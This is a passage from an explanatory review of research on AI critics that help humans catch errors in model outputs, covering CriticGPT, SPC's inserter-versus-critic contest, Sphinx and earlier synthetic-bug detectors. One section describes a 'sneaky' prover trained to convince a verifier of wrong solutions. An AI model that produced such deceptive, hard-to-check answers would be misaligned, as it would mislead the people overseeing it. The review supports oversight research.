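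To separate the effect of training from that of search, McAleese and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a CriticGPT that used PPO but not FSBS. They repeated the comparison with smaller models, the smallest of which used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute (the computation used in its initial training on text). Across these sizes, raters substantially preferred the trained critics, which also missed fewer inserted bugs.

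Larger models missed fewer bugs even without critic training. From ChatGPT's trend, the researchers estimated that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the trend continues well beyond the largest model tested. The estimate also applies only to inserted bugs, which CriticGPT had practised on and ChatGPT had not. It therefore measures the benefit of that practice on similar bugs, not CriticGPT's improvement at code review in general.

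ChatGPT had received more fine-tuning than CriticGPT, so the amount of fine-tuning does not explain CriticGPT's lead. The researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, for a duration and with settings closer to CriticGPT's. That version caught the fewest inserted bugs of the models compared. Adding FSBS generally improved the catch rate for both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, so both the training and the search contributed to the final result.

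### Errors that the reference bug does not cover

The contractor still has to judge, without help, comments about any other errors in ChatGPT's code, so a critic that finds such errors can be rated lower for it.

Suppose the user had also said that some intervals might be reversed, as (5, 3) instead of (3, 5). ChatGPT's function does not handle this, and the contractor misses the problem while inserting a bug by changing `<=` to `<`. One critique names only the inserted bug, and another names both errors. Both receive the same CBI rating. If the contractor checks the second critique's extra comment, that critique should win because it is more comprehensive. If the contractor assumes the original code was correct, the true comment looks like a hallucinated bug and the less complete critique wins.

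The reward model then learns from a comparison that penalized the critic for finding a natural error. Contractors agreed less on comprehensiveness and hallucinated bugs, which suggests that they did not judge such comments consistently. A high catch rate on inserted bugs would not reveal the problem, because CBI measures only whether a critique names the inserted bug.

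## What CriticGPT found among errors nobody inserted

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on errors nobody had inserted, drawn from three sources. For bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by ChatGPT or by unaided people. CriticGPT also found faults in answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. An early version did not significantly help people on hard competition problems.

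### Bugs that a rater had already caught

Contractors reviewed ChatGPT code containing known natural bugs, either alone or starting from a draft critique by CriticGPT. Other contractors compared these critiques with those the models wrote alone. They did not know who had written each critique, but they could see the earlier rater's description of the bug. More experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the comparisons, a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks.

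| Comparison on natural bugs | Preferred | Published 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58.4–67.2% |
| Person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 55.8–65.0% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 56.7–68.7% |

McAleese and colleagues label their intervals as 69%, which means they extend about one standard error either side of the estimate, compared with about two for the conventional 95% interval. The last column widens the published intervals to 95%, assuming normally distributed errors. All three results stay clearly above 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

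Two of the figures round to 63% and are easy to confuse. The one in the paper's abstract compares CriticGPT with people, while the one in OpenAI's announcement compares it with ChatGPT.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 62.8% of the time on natural ones. In Elo terms, its lead shrank from more than 240 points to about 90. Some of this drop may have occurred because what CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs didn't fully transfer to natural ones. But people also reviewed the natural bugs better because those bugs were easier to find, so CriticGPT's lead would have shrunk even if its critiques had been equally good on both sets.

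The comparison with ChatGPT doesn't depend on how well people did, but it measures overall preference, which reflects style and false claims as well as the bugs found. OpenAI says CriticGPT was preferred partly because it produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, so the 62.7% preference for CriticGPT is not evidence that it found more natural bugs than ChatGPT.

The test leaves out bugs that raters overlooked, which matters more. Suppose ChatGPT's code contains 100 bugs, raters catch 40, and a critic catches 28 of those 40. The critic's recall on the test is 70%, but its recall on all 100 bugs could be anywhere from 28% to 88%, depending on how many of the other 60 it catches.

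OpenAI had not solved this problem by late 2025. Trębacz describes a test of the company's newer code reviewer on issues that people had already identified, and acknowledges that the test can't show whether any additional findings are correct. The reviewer found more of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Data from daily use also covers new findings. Developers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on proposed changes written entirely by Codex, and 53% of those on changes written by people. This evidence is indirect because the reviewer differs greatly from CriticGPT, and a developer may act on a comment that is only a nitpick.

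### More complete critiques and more false claims

The separate ratings better indicate what CriticGPT found. On natural bugs, its critiques were comprehensive more often than ChatGPT's. People who started from its drafts wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

As with inserted bugs, people working alone made the fewest false or trivial claims, followed by people with CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT's rate was "still quite high".

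These rates count critiques with at least one bad comment, so they rise with the number of comments. If each comment independently has a 10% chance of being false, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with five has a 41% chance. People wrote fewer comments than the models, so a smaller share of their critiques would have contained a bad comment even if each comment had been no more reliable than a model's.

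To compare critics whose critiques differed in length, the researchers plotted how comprehensive each critic was against how well it avoided nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Changing the length setting in Force Sampling Beam Search moved CriticGPT along a curve, because longer critiques covered more problems but also made more bad claims. The curve is called a *Pareto frontier* because no setting on it improves one quality without worsening the other.

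People working with CriticGPT made fewer bad claims than any equally comprehensive model critic working alone. This is probably because a person can delete false comments and keep true ones, whereas shortening a critique with a length setting discards both. Raters did not clearly prefer these joint critiques to CriticGPT's own, however. Critiques by people with CriticGPT beat those by unaided people 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques did so 62.8% of the time, with overlapping confidence intervals.

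Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest this is because CriticGPT had received less fine-tuning than ChatGPT, and because its training had made it more conservative, so its claims were much more precise but it missed more. The search restored the missing coverage, but it could not replace the training. With the same search and reward model, ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

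Nobody knows which point on the curve is best for checking training data. To find out, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each point, train a model on each set, and compare the models, which was too expensive.

The answer depends partly on how false claims affect the people who read them. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, but it doesn't say how often.

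Studies of other kinds of AI assistance provide conflicting indirect evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on examples where the model was wrong. Showing them two outputs with opposing judgements seemed to reduce the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

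The results were more encouraging in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked legal requirements with an AI system's recommendations. They caught most of the incorrect recommendations, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses from bad advice. A default judgment has a fixed list of requirements, which may make a wrong recommendation easier to recognise than an obscure claim about a Python library.

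### Signs that training narrowed the critic

For most of the project, McAleese and colleagues judged their critics mainly by how many inserted bugs they caught, which risked favoring methods that worked only on inserted bugs. To check for this, they plotted each critic's catch rate on inserted bugs against the share of its critiques on natural bugs that were comprehensive, meaning they left out no clear and severe problem. That share ranged from roughly 45% to 70% across the critics, so even the best critic left out such a problem in about three critiques out of ten.

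CriticGPT without search performed better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues say it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs, but they do not list these types.

A calculation shows how reinforcement learning could produce this result. Suppose a critic looks for signs that a program ignores part of the user's request. It finds them in 80% of programs that have this fault and in 5% of those that don't.

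| Programs with the fault | Suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 2% | 25% |

When a critic suspects a type of fault that is common in the code it reviews, reporting it is usually right. But if contractors rarely insert that type of fault, the same suspicion is wrong three times out of four during training, and raters penalise the critic for hallucinating. The critic then learns not to report such faults, even though it can still detect them as well as before, and so it leaves them unreported in natural code, where they are common.

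This explanation also fits the finding that the search improved results on both sets of bugs. The search forces the critic to write more comments, which could make it report possible bugs that training had taught it to leave out. McAleese and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The comparison is imperfect because it uses a different measure for each set. A critic can catch an inserted bug by naming a single fault, but a comprehensive critique has to cover every severe problem. A critic that learned to write shorter critiques could therefore lose more on the second measure without forgetting any type of error. McAleese and colleagues' observations about the omitted types are better evidence of narrowing than the difference between the two scores.

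On natural bugs, however, CriticGPT without search had both higher precision and higher recall than the second ChatGPT. The researchers had trained this ChatGPT on a budget closer to CriticGPT's, and they even chose the saved version that caught the most inserted bugs in validation tests.

CriticGPT gained both precision and recall, so it must have learned something useful about natural bugs from its training. Greater caution alone would have raised its precision but lowered its recall. The two findings are compatible because a critic can get better at finding natural bugs overall while neglecting some types, and the loss appears only in comparison with a model that had a larger training budget.

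The comparison doesn't show which part of the training helped. Over two-fifths of CriticGPT's examples were unmodified answers, as estimated from the token counts. The comparable ChatGPT was trained only on general assistant data, so CriticGPT may have benefited from training on critiques of any kind, including critiques of natural errors.

### Training without inserted bugs

Removing the altered code from the training data let the researchers separate these possibilities. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified answers did far worse on inserted bugs, as expected, but also on natural bugs. Training on inserted bugs therefore seems to have improved performance on natural ones. Of all the CriticGPT results, this one bears most directly on whether inserting errors is worthwhile.

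This finding is also one of the least thoroughly documented. GPT-4, which graded the critiques, belongs to the same family of models as the critics, so it may share their blind spots and accept false claims that a knowledgeable person would reject. McAleese and colleagues did not present human evaluations of these critics. They call the drop severe but give no figures, and they say the finding applies only to the computing budget they used.

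Even if the drop is as large as McAleese and colleagues suggest, its cause is unclear. They attribute it to the less consistent ratings of unmodified answers, but these critics were also trained on fewer severe bugs and fewer examples overall.

These explanations lead to different advice. If consistent ratings matter most, a developer could get much of the benefit from natural bugs with good written descriptions, without inserting any. If practice on severe and subtle bugs matters most, the natural bugs that raters have caught would be a poor substitute, because they are easier and less severe. To decide between the explanations, a developer could train one critic on described natural bugs and another on the same number of described inserted bugs, then test both on natural errors.

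### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues searched for overlooked errors in a large subset of ChatGPT's training data in which the first rater had called every answer "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they also differed from CriticGPT's training data.

The researchers used CriticGPT without search to generate one critique of each answer. If the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave flawless answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

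The critic thus led people to hundreds of apparent errors that the first rater had missed, in kinds of task it had not been trained on. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% applies to flawless-rated answers in general, so the two percentages do not show that people find four times as many errors with CriticGPT. The total number of errors found depends on how many answers CriticGPT flagged, as the following figures for 1,000 answers show.

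| Procedure | Answers that a person reviews | Answers downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Second look at every answer, without critiques | 1,000 | 60 |
| Review with critiques, if CriticGPT flags 10% | 100 | 24 |
| Review with critiques, if CriticGPT flags 25% | 250 | 60 |
| Review with critiques, if CriticGPT flags 50% | 500 | 120 |

If CriticGPT flagged fewer than a quarter of the answers, having people recheck every answer without critiques would have led to more downgrades. Checking only the flagged answers would still have saved a lot of work, since one in four of them led to a downgrade, compared with about one in 17 when people rechecked answers without critiques.

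The downgrades are also judgements rather than confirmed errors. A contractor may accept a confident but wrong critique, especially outside code, where there may be no program to run. Some of the 24% could therefore be good answers that contractors rated lower because of a hallucinated problem. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of contractors, one with the critiques and one without, and have experts check every downgrade.

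In the other 76% of flagged cases, the contractor did not confirm a substantial problem. Some of those critiques may have made true but minor points, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 76%. Still, automatically downgrading every flagged answer would usually have been a mistake.

When the researchers prioritised tasks whose critiques the reward model scored highly, contractors were more likely to find a problem and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations. This suggests that the reward model could to some extent identify good critiques in subjects other than code. Its scores can help people decide which answers to check first.

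### Competition problems

All the results so far rely on somebody's opinion of a critique or an answer. Programming competitions allow a more objective test, because automatic tests determine whether a solution is correct. McAleese and colleagues used problems similar to those in DeepMind's Code Contests dataset. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed.

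Contractors from the usual pool had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, and they could not run the code. Some saw a critique of each solution and others saw none. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply on harder problems, so a critic had plenty of room to help. The critiques improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

This task penalises false alarms in a way that a test on known bugs does not. Suppose a critic reports a serious problem in the failing solution with probability *r* and in the passing solution with probability *f*. A person who relies entirely on the critic chooses the solution without a reported problem, and guesses if the critic objects to both or to neither. If the two reports are independent, the person is right with probability

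½ + (*r* − *f*)/2.

| *r* (failing solution) | *f* (passing solution) | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 52.5% |

A critic that flags almost everything would catch most of the bugs in a set where every program is faulty, but it would be nearly useless here.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the negative result mainly to missed bugs, though frequent false alarms may also have contributed. They had used a lot of computation to find solutions hard enough to challenge people, but then generated only one critique of each. The critics could not spot the bugs that remained. The researchers did not explore in depth whether giving the critics much more computation would help.

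The critic was also an early model of GPT-4's size, without the search that made later critiques more comprehensive, so the result may underestimate the final CriticGPT. Competition problems also differ from most of its training data, since they often depend on a clever algorithm rather than on using a library correctly. The result still weakens the project's central assumption that people who see more of an answer's problems will judge the answer better. McAleese and colleagues got broadly negative results in the experiments where they could check those judgements against automatic tests.

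### Errors and effects that remained unmeasured

McAleese and colleagues list the mismatch between inserted and natural errors among the main limitations of their work. They suggest that models trained to insert subtle errors might produce more natural ones, but leave that to later research.

Measuring transfer properly would require a random sample of ChatGPT's answers in which experts had searched for every error, including those that ordinary raters miss. None of the tests used such a sample, so CriticGPT's recall across all natural errors is unknown. Its false alarm rate on correct code is also unknown, and the set of known natural bugs can't be used to measure it because every program in that set contains a bug.

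The tests also do not measure whether the critic leads to better training data and, through it, better models, which was OpenAI's purpose in building it. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would train one model on ratings from people who had critiques and another on ratings from people who did not, then compare the code the two models write, but they considered this too expensive. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new ones. If many raters accept the same false complaint from the same critic, their errors will match, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to avoid correct code.

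## Models that insert the errors

OpenAI spent several months collecting CriticGPT's training data from contractors. A program or language model can insert errors much faster and more cheaply, but without a contractor who has read the task, nobody confirms that the edit made the answer wrong. If an edit leaves the code correct but developers treat it as faulty, they reward the critic for reporting a bug that does not exist.

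### Checking that an edit is an error

Suppose a program makes two edits to the interval function, changing `<=` to `<` and swapping the two values inside `max`. Only the change to `<` introduces a bug, because `max(a, b)` always equals `max(b, a)`. A test on two touching intervals shows the difference, since the function passes it after the swap but fails it after the change to `<`.

Mathematical solutions rarely come with a test for each step, but developers often know the final answer. They can have a model, the *solver*, finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. If the solver usually reaches the right answer from the original step but never from the altered one, they count the altered step as wrong. In formal logic, a program can check directly whether a conclusion follows from the facts before it.

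| Check | What passing it shows | What it requires | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | The altered step does not follow from the earlier ones | Reasoning in a formal language | Errors that the rules cannot express |
| Failing test | The altered program gives a wrong result at least once | Tests that match the task | Bugs that no test triggers |
| Drop in the solver's success | The altered step keeps this solver from the right answer | A known answer and many attempts | Errors from which the solver recovers |

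Training a critic on a harmless edit labelled as an error teaches it to raise false alarms, which is worse than losing a training example by leaving out a real error. If an edit is kept only when it makes a test fail, few harmless edits remain, as long as the tests match the task. But this method favours bugs that existing tests can catch, and a developer who has such tests could run them instead of using a critic.

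### Errors inserted by rule

Chi and Wang (2026) use the logical check in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Theirs labels a step true or false and writes no comments, so it provides only indirect evidence about critics.

The program starts from a conclusion and works backwards to rules and facts that would establish it, while a symbolic prover (software that derives conclusions mechanically) confirms each step. The program then corrupts a step in the middle of this correct chain. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true, but the program changes this conclusion to "the second is false". The prover tests whether the new conclusion follows from the earlier facts, and the program discards the example if it does.

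The program also recomputes every later step as if the corrupted conclusion were true. Otherwise the later steps would contradict the altered one and reveal the edit, as a leftover comment can in altered code. A language model then translates both chains into English, using the same invented character and background for both. Its instructions for the faulty chain forbid words such as "error", "assumes" and "relies", which could reveal the label.

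| Type of error | Number in the 20,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Treating "exactly one is true" as "both or neither" | 3,610 |
| Treating "exactly one is true" as "at least one is true" | 3,609 |
| Confusing "and" with "or" | 3,598 |
| Ignoring a required condition | 1,934 |
| Accepting a true premise with a false consequence | 1,466 |
| Applying a rule backwards | 1,299 |
| Repeating a step that is already established | 1,185 |
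| Letting two steps support each other in a circle | 946 |
| Judging a compound condition by one part | 913 |
| Using a fact before establishing it | 869 |
| Changing a conclusion because a rule's premise is false | 571 |

In more than half of the examples, the error is a confusion between "and", "or" and "exactly one". The mix of errors comes from the program's templates and some later balancing, not from a count of the mistakes that language models make.

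The check also doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is false. In four of the error types (backward rules, repeated steps, circular reasoning and missing facts), the conclusion can be true, so the program checks the order and direction of the steps instead. In one published example, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the faulty chain skips the step establishing that he makes animal-shaped pastries and then relies on it, but every conclusion it states is correct. Many readers would call this a gap in the explanation rather than an error, and a repeated step is closer to a nitpick.

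Chi and Wang also tested the trained models on errors that nobody had inserted. An ordinary model wrote eight solutions to each problem in several sets of logic problems, and the process reward model chose the solution whose lowest-scoring step scored highest. Compared with letting the untrained model choose, this raised the average score from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Taking the most common answer gave 0.574 and 0.540, respectively. The training evidently helped the models choose between solutions, though a model can prefer a good solution without locating the error in a bad one.

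ProcessBench tests this more directly, using mathematical solutions by various language models in which people marked the first wrong step. The average F1 score, which is high only when both missed errors and false alarms are rare, rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The steady rise suggests that some of what the model learned from artificial logic transferred to natural errors in mathematics. But the untrained model scored so low that part of the gain may come from learning the format of the task, and 19.2 is still a poor score.

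*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of inserting errors by rule. The researchers studied answers that cite the wrong value from a table or leave out a row that the question requires. They trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter critic on Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from the WTQ dataset. One version learned from natural errors that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had labelled, and the other from errors that a program had inserted by rule. The critics can reason in writing before giving a verdict, but the researchers graded only the verdict.

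The test covered 3,600 passages from three models on three datasets, half of them with natural errors. The critic trained on natural errors outperformed the untrained critic for every combination of model and dataset, with an overall F1 of 78.2% against 69.5%. The critic trained on inserted errors also outperformed the untrained critic when either the model or the dataset matched its training. It did worse than the untrained critic on FinQA, a set of questions about financial data, and on answers by Llama4-Scout. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had learned peculiarities of the inserted errors.

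The comparison somewhat favours natural errors. Sonnet 3.7, given the correct answers, also labelled the test passages, so the critic trained on its labels may have learned to label passages the way it does. That could explain why this critic beat the one trained on inserted errors, but not why the critic trained on inserted errors did worse than the untrained model.

### Variants that fail a test

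*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) reported detailed results for a coding agent trained on bugs inserted by rules and by a language model. The agent writes a repair for a reported bug and a test meant to reject wrong repairs. Because it produces tests rather than comments, its results are again only indirect evidence about critics.

During training, fixed rules produce variants of the agent's repair, for instance by shifting a boundary or changing a logical condition, and a separate language model writes more. The researchers run the project's reference tests, which the agent never sees, on each variant and keep it as a known error only if it fails them. Systems that insert practice bugs for repair agents, such as BugPilot and Self-play SWE-RL, also rely on failing tests.

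The agent earns a larger reward the more of these wrong programs its test rejects. If there are four and the test rejects three, this part of the reward is 0.75. If the test rejects all four, a bonus of 0.5 raises it from 1 to 1.5. The researchers subtract 0.5 if the test accepts an incorrect repair by the agent, and 0.25 if it rejects a correct one. They give the most weight to whether the repair is correct.

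| Source of the wrong code | Share that the trained agent's tests rejected |
|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 91.0% |
| Other rules | 84.0% |
| A language model not used in training | 79.0% |
| Natural wrong repairs by other models | 74.0% |

The rejection rate fell as the errors became less like those in training, and was 17 percentage points lower for natural errors than for familiar inserted ones. Some of this gap may come from differences in difficulty, which the comparison does not control for. The 74.0% rate was still 12 points higher than before reinforcement learning. The tests also accepted 78.0% of correct alternative repairs, so the agent had not simply learned to reject everything.

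In a separate comparison on a fixed set of natural wrong repairs, the agent's tests rejected 87.4%, while tests from an agent trained with a reward only for correct repairs rejected 78.0%. This suggests that practice on known wrong programs helped beyond reinforcement learning in general. But those programs included both inserted bugs and the agent's own failed attempts at the same repair, which are natural errors. The result therefore supports training on a mixture but doesn't show how much the inserted bugs contributed.

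### Comments from comparing two versions

All these methods produce a wrong answer and a label, but a critic also needs an example of a good comment. For CriticGPT, the contractor wrote one. Sphinx, a Microsoft project (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), generates comments by comparing two versions of a program.

The researchers collected about 200,000 pull requests from popular software projects and kept the accepted ones that changed a single file. For each one, a language model read the description and the accepted changes and wrote an instruction describing what the code should do. The model then received the original file and the instruction, and rewrote the file. Finally, it compared its rewrite with the accepted code and wrote review comments on the differences. About 45,000 examples remained.

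The model's instruction is to solve the problem, not to hide a mistake in the code, so any mistakes in its rewrite are natural errors. The accepted code is an answer key, like the contractor's description of an inserted bug. Using these natural errors avoids the mismatch between inserted and natural errors, at least for that model's errors.

The weakness of this method is that the rewrite can differ from the accepted code without being wrong. The model that compares the two versions should write "No comment" if they work equally well and are of similar quality, but it has to judge this itself, because no tests are run on the rewrite. In one published example, the generated review recommends a stricter type for a text field and explanatory notes for two settings because the accepted code has them. A critic trained on such comments may learn to report departures from one project's preferences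 as errors.

The scores on the Sphinx benchmark have the same limitation. A language model splits each generated review into a checklist of small points, and a language model given another prompt counts how many of them the tested critic mentions. A critic that covers two of five points scores 0.4. The final score gives 90% of the weight to average checklist coverage and 10% to making no comment on programs that need none.

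A critic that answered "No comment" every time would therefore score 10 out of 100. One that covered every checklist but criticized every sound program would score 90. False claims about programs that have a checklist do not lower the score. The score mainly measures recall of the points that the comparing model raised and depends little on precision.

Training raised GPT-4o's score from 29.40 to 41.12, ahead of the best untrained model, GPT-4.1, at 34.23. A smaller model with 14 billion parameters improved from 25.19 to 30.21. The trained critics had practised on reviews from the same process that produced the checklists, so they could have improved by learning which differences usually appear in those reviews. In a survey, 20 reviewers gave the benchmark's reviews and checklists an average of 4.13 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. This rating supports using the checklists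 as a reasonable standard, but does not show that every point on them identifies a bug.

In one experiment, padding had little effect on the checklist score. Zhang and colleagues reward their smaller critics for covering the checklist and penalize long reviews. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter critic wrote excessively long reviews, and its word overlap with the reference reviews fell from 11.52 to 3.25, while its checklist score fell only from 25.73 to 25.35.

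### A contest between inserter and critic

A fixed set of rules or instructions keeps producing the same kinds of errors even after the critic has learned to find them. Training the inserter against the critic is meant to prevent this, because the inserter is rewarded for errors the critic misses.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had already set up such a contest at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A model called the prover wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged them. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role was "helpful" and with solutions that had a wrong final answer when its role was "sneaky". A program could check the final answer against the known one. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky solutions became harder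 for people to judge.

The verifier gave each solution a single score and did not locate the error. The researchers also had a different aim, which was to produce solutions that people could check easily. Their method made the prover less accurate than training for correctness alone did. To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose having a separate model rewrite finished solutions to make them easier to check.

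In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the contest from whole solutions to single steps. Their Self-Play Critic (SPC) reads a mathematics problem, a partial solution and its latest step, then writes a short analysis and judges the step correct or incorrect.

The inserter and the critic both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their initial training data came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual steps of model-written solutions as right or wrong. For some partial solutions, the dataset includes both a correct and an incorrect next step. GPT-4 generated explanations of how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, using five types of error: faulty logic, miscalculation, misunderstood conditions, a wrong rule or formula, and an unsuitable approach. The inserter was trained to imitate 13,000 of these conversions. The first version of the critic,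 called *round 0*, was trained on about 21,800 critiques of PRM800K steps whose verdicts matched the human labels.

The contest then proceeds as follows:

1. A solver writes a correct solution, and the program picks one step at random.
2. The inserter chooses a type of error and rewrites the step.
3. The solver repeatedly finishes the solution from the original step and from the rewrite. The rewrite counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite.
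4. The critic judges the rewritten step. If it finds the error, it receives +1 and the inserter −1. If it misses the error, it receives −1 and the inserter +1.

A rewrite that fails the check in step 3 never reaches the critic, and the inserter is trained on it as a failure. The critic also judges correct steps, so it cannot win by calling every step wrong. As in *SWE-Critix*, the reward depends on the critic's verdict, not its explanation.

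Suppose a problem asks for the area of a 6-by-4 rectangle after both sides have doubled, and the correct step gives the new sides as 12 and 8. If the inserter changes them to 12 and 6, the solver will usually get 72 instead of 96, and the rewrite can pass the check. If the inserter keeps the correct sides but adds that the original perimeter is 22, when it is actually 20, the solver still gets 96 because it doesn't need the perimeter, and the check discards the rewrite.

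The check therefore leaves out errors that the solver ignores or corrects. Such errors may be common. In Yang and colleagues' study of table-reading mistakes, 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's responses on WTQ with such a mistake still reached the right final answer. SPC's rule is stricter than this comparison because it discards an error if the solver recovers from it even once. Which errors it discards also depends on the solver, since a better one will recover from more of them.

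The check can occasionally accept a harmless rewrite too. Suppose the solver makes four attempts from each step and has a 50% chance of success on each attempt. The probability that it succeeds at least three times from the original is 5/16, and the probability that it never succeeds from the rewrite is 1/16, so the harmless rewrite passes about 2% of the time. The critic then loses if it correctly calls the step sound, and the inserter is rewarded for an error that does not exist. A true but distracting statement could also pass by misleading a weak solver.

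The rewrites had to be checked because the inserter often failed to produce an error that mattered, even though it could describe five kinds. Only 21.5% of the first inserter's rewrites defeated a 7-billion-parameter solver. Training raised the share to 33.6%, but it fell to 12.1% when the researchers left the failed rewrites out of the inserter's training.

### SPC on natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on natural errors that people had labelled. Each test contained equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, so guessing would score about 50% on average. The PRM800K test comes from the same dataset as the critic's initial training data, so ProcessBench and DeltaBench are better tests of transfer. DeltaBench is the hardest because its solutions come from models that reason at length, while SPC trained on short solutions.

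| Test | Result | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K | Average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| | Wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| | Correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench | Average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| | Wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| | Correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

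The average rose on all three tests. The ProcessBench test has 3,400 steps, which gives each figure a standard error of roughly 0.7 percentage points. The 6.0-point gain in round 1 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the further 0.9-point gain in round 2 could be.

On DeltaBench, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. The round 0 critic caught 64.0% of wrong steps and wrongly flagged 54.1% of correct ones. After two rounds, these rates fell to 52.8% and 31.8%, which raised the critic's precision on this balanced test from about 54% to 62%.

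SPC became better at telling wrong steps from correct ones, so greater caution does not fully explain the change. A critic that only became more reluctant to object would lose true and false objections in similar proportions, but SPC lost far more false ones. The round 0 version is still better for finding as many errors as possible in long solutions.

The round 0 critic had already trained on natural errors, so these results do not show that a critic can learn about them from inserted errors alone. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 62.8% on ProcessBench. Training on the PRM800K critiques added 8.0 points, and the contest added another 6.9. Only the 6.9-point gain could come from the inserted errors, and it could also come from the switch from imitation in round 0 to reinforcement learning in the later rounds. A critic trained by reinforcement learning on PRM800K's natural errors might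 have improved too, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

The critic also checked each step as a solver wrote it, and the solver tried again, up to five times, if the critic objected. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 78.0% to 83.0%. For a solver that reasons at length, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 92.3% on MATH500 but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on AIME2024, a smaller and harder set.

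The contest stopped helping once the critic became much stronger than the inserter. After round 1, the inserter fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, so most of the new errors were ones the critic could already find. When the researchers added data from this match to the first round's data and trained another critic, the ProcessBench average fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

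They then matched the improved inserter against the round 0 critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They trained the round 0 critic on the data from this match and the first round to produce the final version, which averaged 77.7%. An inserter trained against a critic therefore does not automatically keep supplying useful errors, and the developers had to choose an older critic to keep the match close. They also needed human-labelled natural errors to notice the decline, because the critic's high win rate against the inserter did not reveal it.

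## Earlier detectors trained on synthetic errors in code and summaries

Between 2019 and 2022, before CriticGPT, researchers trained detectors for simple bugs in Python code and false statements in news summaries. They trained the detectors on inserted errors, which they called *synthetic*, and tested them on natural errors more thoroughly than CriticGPT was tested. The detectors were small classifiers with at most a few hundred million parameters. They labelled an input right or wrong, and some also pointed to the faulty word, but none wrote comments, so they provide only indirect evidence about critics. Their tests also included a large amount of correct code, which CriticGPT's tests lacked.

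### Different errors and a different base rate

A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. For a detector trained on inserted errors, there are usually two such differences. Real errors differ in kind from inserted ones, and the *base rate*, the share of reviewed answers that contain an error, is much lower in use than in training. Developers often train detectors on sets in which at least half of the examples are wrong, but most code in a working project is correct. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites an estimate of about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones.

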